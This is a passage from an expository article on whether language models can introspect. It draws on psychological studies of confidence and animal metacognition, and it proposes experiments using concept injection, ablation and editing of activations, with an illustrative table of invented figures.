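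The alarm interpretation is better supported for now because it requires only features that serve ordinary functions and a default answer that an injection can weaken. The researchers conclude that Gemma has a genuine anomaly detection mechanism, but say it is difficult to distinguish simulated introspection from real introspection.

Even a mechanism that truly monitors injections might not monitor a model's ordinary states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* describes models trained to report simple internal signals, such as the activation of one neuron. The models used overlapping but different sets of attention heads for natural values and for values that researchers inserted. The heads for inserted values often behaved like gates, attending to the relevant token only when a value was inserted.

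## Experiments that could show a metacognitive representation

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem for decades. Someone who says she is 90% sure of an answer may be assessing her own thinking or only expressing how strong the evidence was. Psychologists and biologists have devised experiments to distinguish the two, which suggest what to try with language models and which results to distrust.

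### Confidence that needs no monitor

Suppose she must say whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, begin with a first-order account, in which a single noisy impression of the motion, $x$, determines both her answer and her confidence. She answers "right" if $x$ is positive and "left" if it is negative. If the two directions are equally likely and produce impressions that average $+1$ and $-1$, with variance $\sigma^2$, then the probability that she is right is

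$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|x|/\sigma^2}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, an impression of 0.05 makes her 52% confident and one of 1.5 makes her 95% confident. She will be right more often when she is more confident, but her confidence is a judgment about the dots, and nothing in this process represents her decision.

The same model reproduces a pattern that looks much more like self-monitoring. As the motion gets stronger, people typically become more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong, as if they had noticed their mistakes. But when the motion is strong, an impression on the wrong side of zero is usually close to zero, so a single impression is enough to produce low confidence in these errors.

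A good score on a test of metacognition does not require a monitor either. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish metacognitive sensitivity, how well someone's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones, from bias, her overall level of confidence. A shy person may rate every answer as uncertain without lacking insight, and a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy does not separate sensitivity from bias. Sensitivity also depends on the task, since someone who is guessing cannot tell her lucky guesses from her unlucky ones.

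Fleming and Lau recommend a measure by Maniscalco and Lau that deals with both problems. It starts from $d'$, a standard score for how well someone can tell the two stimuli apart. It then asks what $d'$ an ideal judge would need in order to produce the observed match between confidence and accuracy, and calls the answer meta-$d'$. Metacognitive efficiency is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

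A ratio of 0.7 means that a person loses 30% of the evidence behind her decision when she judges her confidence. The woman with one impression loses none, so her ratio is 1 even though she monitors nothing. The ratio measures how well confidence tracks accuracy, but not how the confidence arises.

### Inferring the state behind one's own answer

In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, one impression drives the answer and a different but correlated impression, $x_c$, is available for judging it. The system that judges confidence cannot see the impression behind the answer, so it has to infer it. If $a$ is the answer and $d$ the true direction, her confidence is

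$$z = P(a = d \mid x_c, a).$$

In this model, she can think that her answer is probably wrong. With only one impression she couldn't, because she would have given the other answer if the evidence had favored it. People do notice their own errors, often very quickly, but this rules out only the simplest first-order account. Someone who keeps taking in evidence about the dots after answering could also come to doubt her answer.

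A more distinctive prediction is that giving an answer should change her confidence, because the answer is evidence about the hidden impression. Fleming and Daw point to an experiment in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram. Those who rated their confidence after deciding were better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones than those who rated it before.

Fleming and Daw describe second-order computation as equivalent to judging someone else's performance. An onlooker who saw the dots and heard the answer could make the same judgment, so second-order computation in their sense does not require privileged access. This makes second-order computation harder to test in language models, which can read their own answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the activations of Gemma models just after an answer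 predicted whether the models would later abstain, beyond what surface measures of confidence predicted. This fits a second-order account, in which confidence is computed after the choice. But the answer was already in the text, so the model may have been judging it as any reader would, and Lindsey's internality condition excludes judgments made that way.

### Monkeys that decline a test

Although animals can't describe their confidence, they can act on it. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton in which rhesus monkeys had to recognize an image after a delay. On some trials they could decline the test and take a less preferred food instead. They declined after long delays, when their memory was worse, but they still did well on the long-delay tests they chose to take.

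Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, argues that such a monkey needs only a rule like "take the test if X was on the screen, otherwise decline", where X is whatever its memory supplies. If no image comes to mind, it declines, without having to represent that it has forgotten. A person who followed the same rule might say, "I took the test if I could remember the picture," even though she need not have represented her own memory to follow it.

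The rule also predicts the result of *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, in which monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. Some researchers respond to first-order explanations by citing later experiments in which opting out was not tied to particular stimuli or rewards. Those experiments make learned associations a less plausible explanation, but the rule depends on a memory rather than an association.

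Carruthers proposes an experiment that could distinguish between the accounts in people. People who have difficulty representing mental states should still decline hard tests sensibly, but their reports of their own uncertainty should match their performance less well. He knew of no one who had tried this experiment.

Singh and colleagues recount that progress in the dispute over animals eventually required neural evidence, and cite Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*. That study trained rats to sort odors, varied the difficulty, and recorded from neurons. According to *Metacognition in human decision-making*, it claimed to have found neurons that encode confidence. These neurons are still compatible with a first-order account, because a neuron that tracked the size of $x$ would also track confidence. Masset,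 Ott and colleagues therefore say, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, that a confidence signal that supports metacognition should arise regardless of the source of the information and guide several kinds of behavior.

### What Singh and colleagues would look for

Similarly, Singh and colleagues list three properties that would be stronger, though not conclusive, evidence that an activation in a language model represents the model's own processing.

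One sign of a metacognitive representation is that it generalizes in a way that fits its supposed content. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, while a representation of some property of one layer can be narrower. Rubin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fornasiere and colleagues reporting that models recognize both random noise in their activations and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations. This is the kind of breadth a representation of abnormality should have. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained detectors lack it, since they missed nearly all the vectors made by one unfamiliar method.

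*Unsure but Certain* (2026) fitted a classifier to the activations of a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage gradually instead of writing it token by token. The classifier predicted whether the model's answers to math problems were right, and it kept working when the prompts were corrupted in new ways. It added almost nothing on science questions, although a classifier fitted to those questions did well. The first classifier was therefore probably detecting something narrower than "my answer is right".

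Another property of a metacognitive representation is that later processes use the activation as information about the model's processing, for example to hedge. The best evidence of this concerns confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, and later repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The models' confidence in the first round predicted when they would abstain in the second. Steering Gemma-3-27B with a vector for high confidence made it abstain less, and steering it with the reverse of that vector made it abstain more.

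Kumaran and colleagues consider this consistent with metacognitive control, but Carruthers's rule would explain it too. A model could answer when one option is strong enough and abstain otherwise, without representing that it is unsure. The vector is also a slightly awkward tool here, because they made it by contrasting questions by how much more confident the model was in its best answer than in abstaining. It may therefore encode an inclination to abstain, which would explain why it changes how often the model abstains.

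A stronger test of whether the model uses the representation would inject a concept while the model answers an ordinary quiz question, with no mention of injections in the prompt. If the model represents its processing as disturbed, it might recheck its answer or express less confidence. Activating the candidate representation without an injection should then have the same effect.

### An experiment that separates the cue from the content

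The remaining property is that researchers can separate what an activation supposedly represents from the cue that triggers it. Singh and colleagues suggest such trials for their hypothetical norm detector, which responds only to an activation's length. Their three-way test adds unusual text, which lets one experiment compare three mechanisms.

The researchers should first say what they think the model represents. Suppose they think it represents that the text does not account for one of its active concepts. They then vary three things independently.

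1. **Injection.** They inject a concept on half the trials.
2. **Length.** On half the trials the activations are unusually long. An ordinary injection lengthens them. To inject without doing so, the researchers shrink the result back to its original length:

$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert v_c}{\big\lVert h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert v_c\big\rVert}.$$

To get activations with a large norm without an injection, they look for ordinary prompts that happen to produce them. Scaling up the activations would be easier, but that is itself an intervention, and a good monitor might correctly report it.

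3. **Text.** Half the prompts contain something out of place, such as a paragraph about sushi in a conversation about tax. It should not tell the model to talk about sushi, because the model could then mention sushi out of obedience.

On every trial, the researchers ask the model whether it notices a concept that the text does not account for. The table shows how often each of three mechanisms would lead it to say "yes". The numbers are invented, based on the assumptions that each mechanism produces a "yes" 80% of the time when something triggers it and 5% of the time otherwise, and that length does not affect the anomaly detector.

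| Concept injected | Activations | Text | Anomaly detector | Norm detector | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Normal | Ordinary | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| No | Normal | Odd | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| No | Long | Ordinary | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| No | Long | Odd | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Yes | Normal | Ordinary | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Yes | Normal | Odd | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Yes | Long | Ordinary | 80% | 80% | 80% |
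| Yes | Long | Odd | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The usual injection experiment compares only the first row with the seventh, where all three mechanisms give identical results. A real model is unlikely to match any column exactly, so the researchers would estimate how much each factor contributes. If $I$, $N$ and $T$ equal 1 for an injection, a long activation and odd text, and 0 otherwise, they can fit

$$P(\text{yes}) = b_0 + b_I I + b_N N + b_T T + b_{IT}\, I T.$$

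Only $b_I$ is large for the monitor, at 75 percentage points, and only $b_N$ is large for the norm detector. For the anomaly detector, $b_I$ and $b_T$ are both 75 points and $b_{IT}$ is −75, because odd text adds nothing once an injection has triggered the detector.

Results like the monitor's would rule out the possibilities in the other two columns but would not prove that the model has a metacognitive representation. Singh and colleagues point out that a first-order process could recognize the signature of an injection. Testing the model on kinds of intervention it has never encountered, such as activations copied from another conversation, would make such recognition less likely.

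Results like the anomaly detector's would be harder to interpret than they seem. Zou and colleagues hold that a model that detects a change inside itself has introspective access, provided its report is grounded and internal and does not translate the change directly into an answer. They therefore do not treat anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection. A model might represent one of its thoughts as out of place and still be fooled by the paragraph about sushi. The crossed design can therefore show what a signal responds to, but other tests are needed to show whether the model represents it.

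As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published the full design, although researchers have run parts of it. Zou and colleagues tested random vectors of the same length. They also put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting the concept, and their models rarely identified its position. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) comes closer to the full design, using models that process images as well as text. It varies what the image shows independently of the injected concept, and includes controls for random directions and for a bias toward answering "yes".

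### Adding an outside observer

The same trials can also measure privileged access. Researchers would train a second model on the target's past prompts and answers, then ask it on each new trial whether the target had received an injection. This second model sees only text, and the injections vary independently of the text, so it would be right 50% of the time. With the invented figures in the table, the monitor is right on 87.5% of trials, the anomaly detector on about 69% and the norm detector on 50%.

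In the usual experiment, each of the three would have a 37.5-point advantage over this observer. The crossed design leaves the monitor's advantage unchanged, halves the anomaly detector's to about 19 points and removes the norm detector's. An advantage in the crossed design is therefore much more informative than one in the usual experiment, but still can't establish second-order computation, because the anomaly detector still has an advantage.

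A second observer could receive the length of the activations as well as the text. It would do no better than the first, because each length is equally common with and without an injection. Including it would still be a useful check, because a better result would show that the conditions were not properly balanced.

### Deleting the candidate representation

Suppose the researchers have found a direction $m$ in the activations that seems to represent an unaccounted-for thought. They can remove it and see what the model loses.

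The first-order task can be the question about the animal that spins webs, which Claude answered with 6 legs after the swap from "spider" to "ant". Suppose a model also reports, when asked, that it notices a thought about ants. If $m$ has length one and $\mu_0$ is the average of $m \cdot h$ in runs without an intervention, the researchers change each activation to

$$h' = h - (m \cdot h - \mu_0)\, m.$$

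If the direction supports only the report, deleting it should stop the model from reporting the thought, but the model should still answer 6. As a hypothetical example, reports might fall from 80% to 10% while the answer stays at 6 in about 90% of runs. The researchers should also delete other directions of similar importance, to check that the effect doesn't come from general damage to the model.

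This result would show that the report depends on something the first-order task does not need. But a mechanism that only makes the model say "yes" would produce the same result. Restoring the gates in Gemma reduced detection much more than naming. That experiment is a partial version of this test and has the same weakness.

A more revealing experiment would delete the thought about ants and leave $m$ alone. The researchers would remove the ant pattern from every layer after the one where $m$ forms, and from the stored results that attention can reach. The model's answer should then return to 8. The report should also disappear if it comes directly from the ant pattern, but if it comes through $m$, the model should keep reporting a thought it no longer has. Such a false report would be good evidence for $s \rightarrow m \rightarrow r$ over $s \rightarrow r$.

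If every deletion harmed both the report and the task, the model might still have a metacognitive representation. Singh and colleagues treat separability as a testable sign of such a representation, not as part of its definition, and on some theories of representation a single state could support both the report and the task.

Brain studies suggest that the separation is possible. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex Enhances Self-Reported Confidence*, a weak current over the left orbitofrontal cortex made people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, without affecting how many they got right. It is less clear which region matters. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* found that disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex caused no such impairment in macaques, though the animals did not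 report their confidence.

The nearest result in a language model comes from *Unsure but Certain*. It steered the model along the direction its classifier used, which changed how strongly the model endorsed its own answer far more than steering along random directions did. Accuracy did not measurably change. But steering toward "correct" made the model endorse its answer less. A direction that represented "my answer is right" should have had the opposite effect, so this direction can separate confidence from correctness without representing what its label suggests.

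### Editing the report's source

Deletion can't show what a representation is about, whereas an edit might. The researchers would leave the thought about ants in place and change only the candidate representation, so that it says "dog". If $\mu_c$ is the average activation when they inject concept $c$, and $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the candidate's directions, they apply

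$$h' = h + P(\mu_{\text{dog}} - \mu_{\text{ant}}).$$

The model should then answer that the animal has 6 legs but report thinking about dogs. If it answers 4, the edit has changed the thought itself. If it still reports thinking about ants, its report comes from something other than the edited representation.

The edit could also produce a report of "dog" through causal bypassing, by just making the word more likely. To check for this, the researchers could ask the edited model for the concept's number in a shuffled list instead of its name. They could also ask it what someone else in the conversation is thinking about. If the model says that everyone is thinking about dogs, the edit has not specifically changed a representation of the model's own thought. An edit that passed these checks and left the number of legs at 6 would be the most direct evidence available, though a skeptic could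 still question whether the edited state represents a thought or is only a label that the model attaches to its answer.

A model might fail this test because it registers an injection but not its content, as Lederman and Mahowald's models may do. It would then have no concept to edit, so its failure would not count against Lindsey's condition.

Zou and colleagues made a simpler edit to a report's source. They injected a concept at one word, then forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different word. On average across their tests, all three models named the second word more often than any other, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. The report therefore follows what these heads attend to, even when the injection is somewhere else. But this edit changes where the heads get their information, not the content of a representation. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added an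 activation for the false answer, they changed the first-order state along with the report. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have edited a model's representation of its own thought without also changing the thought.
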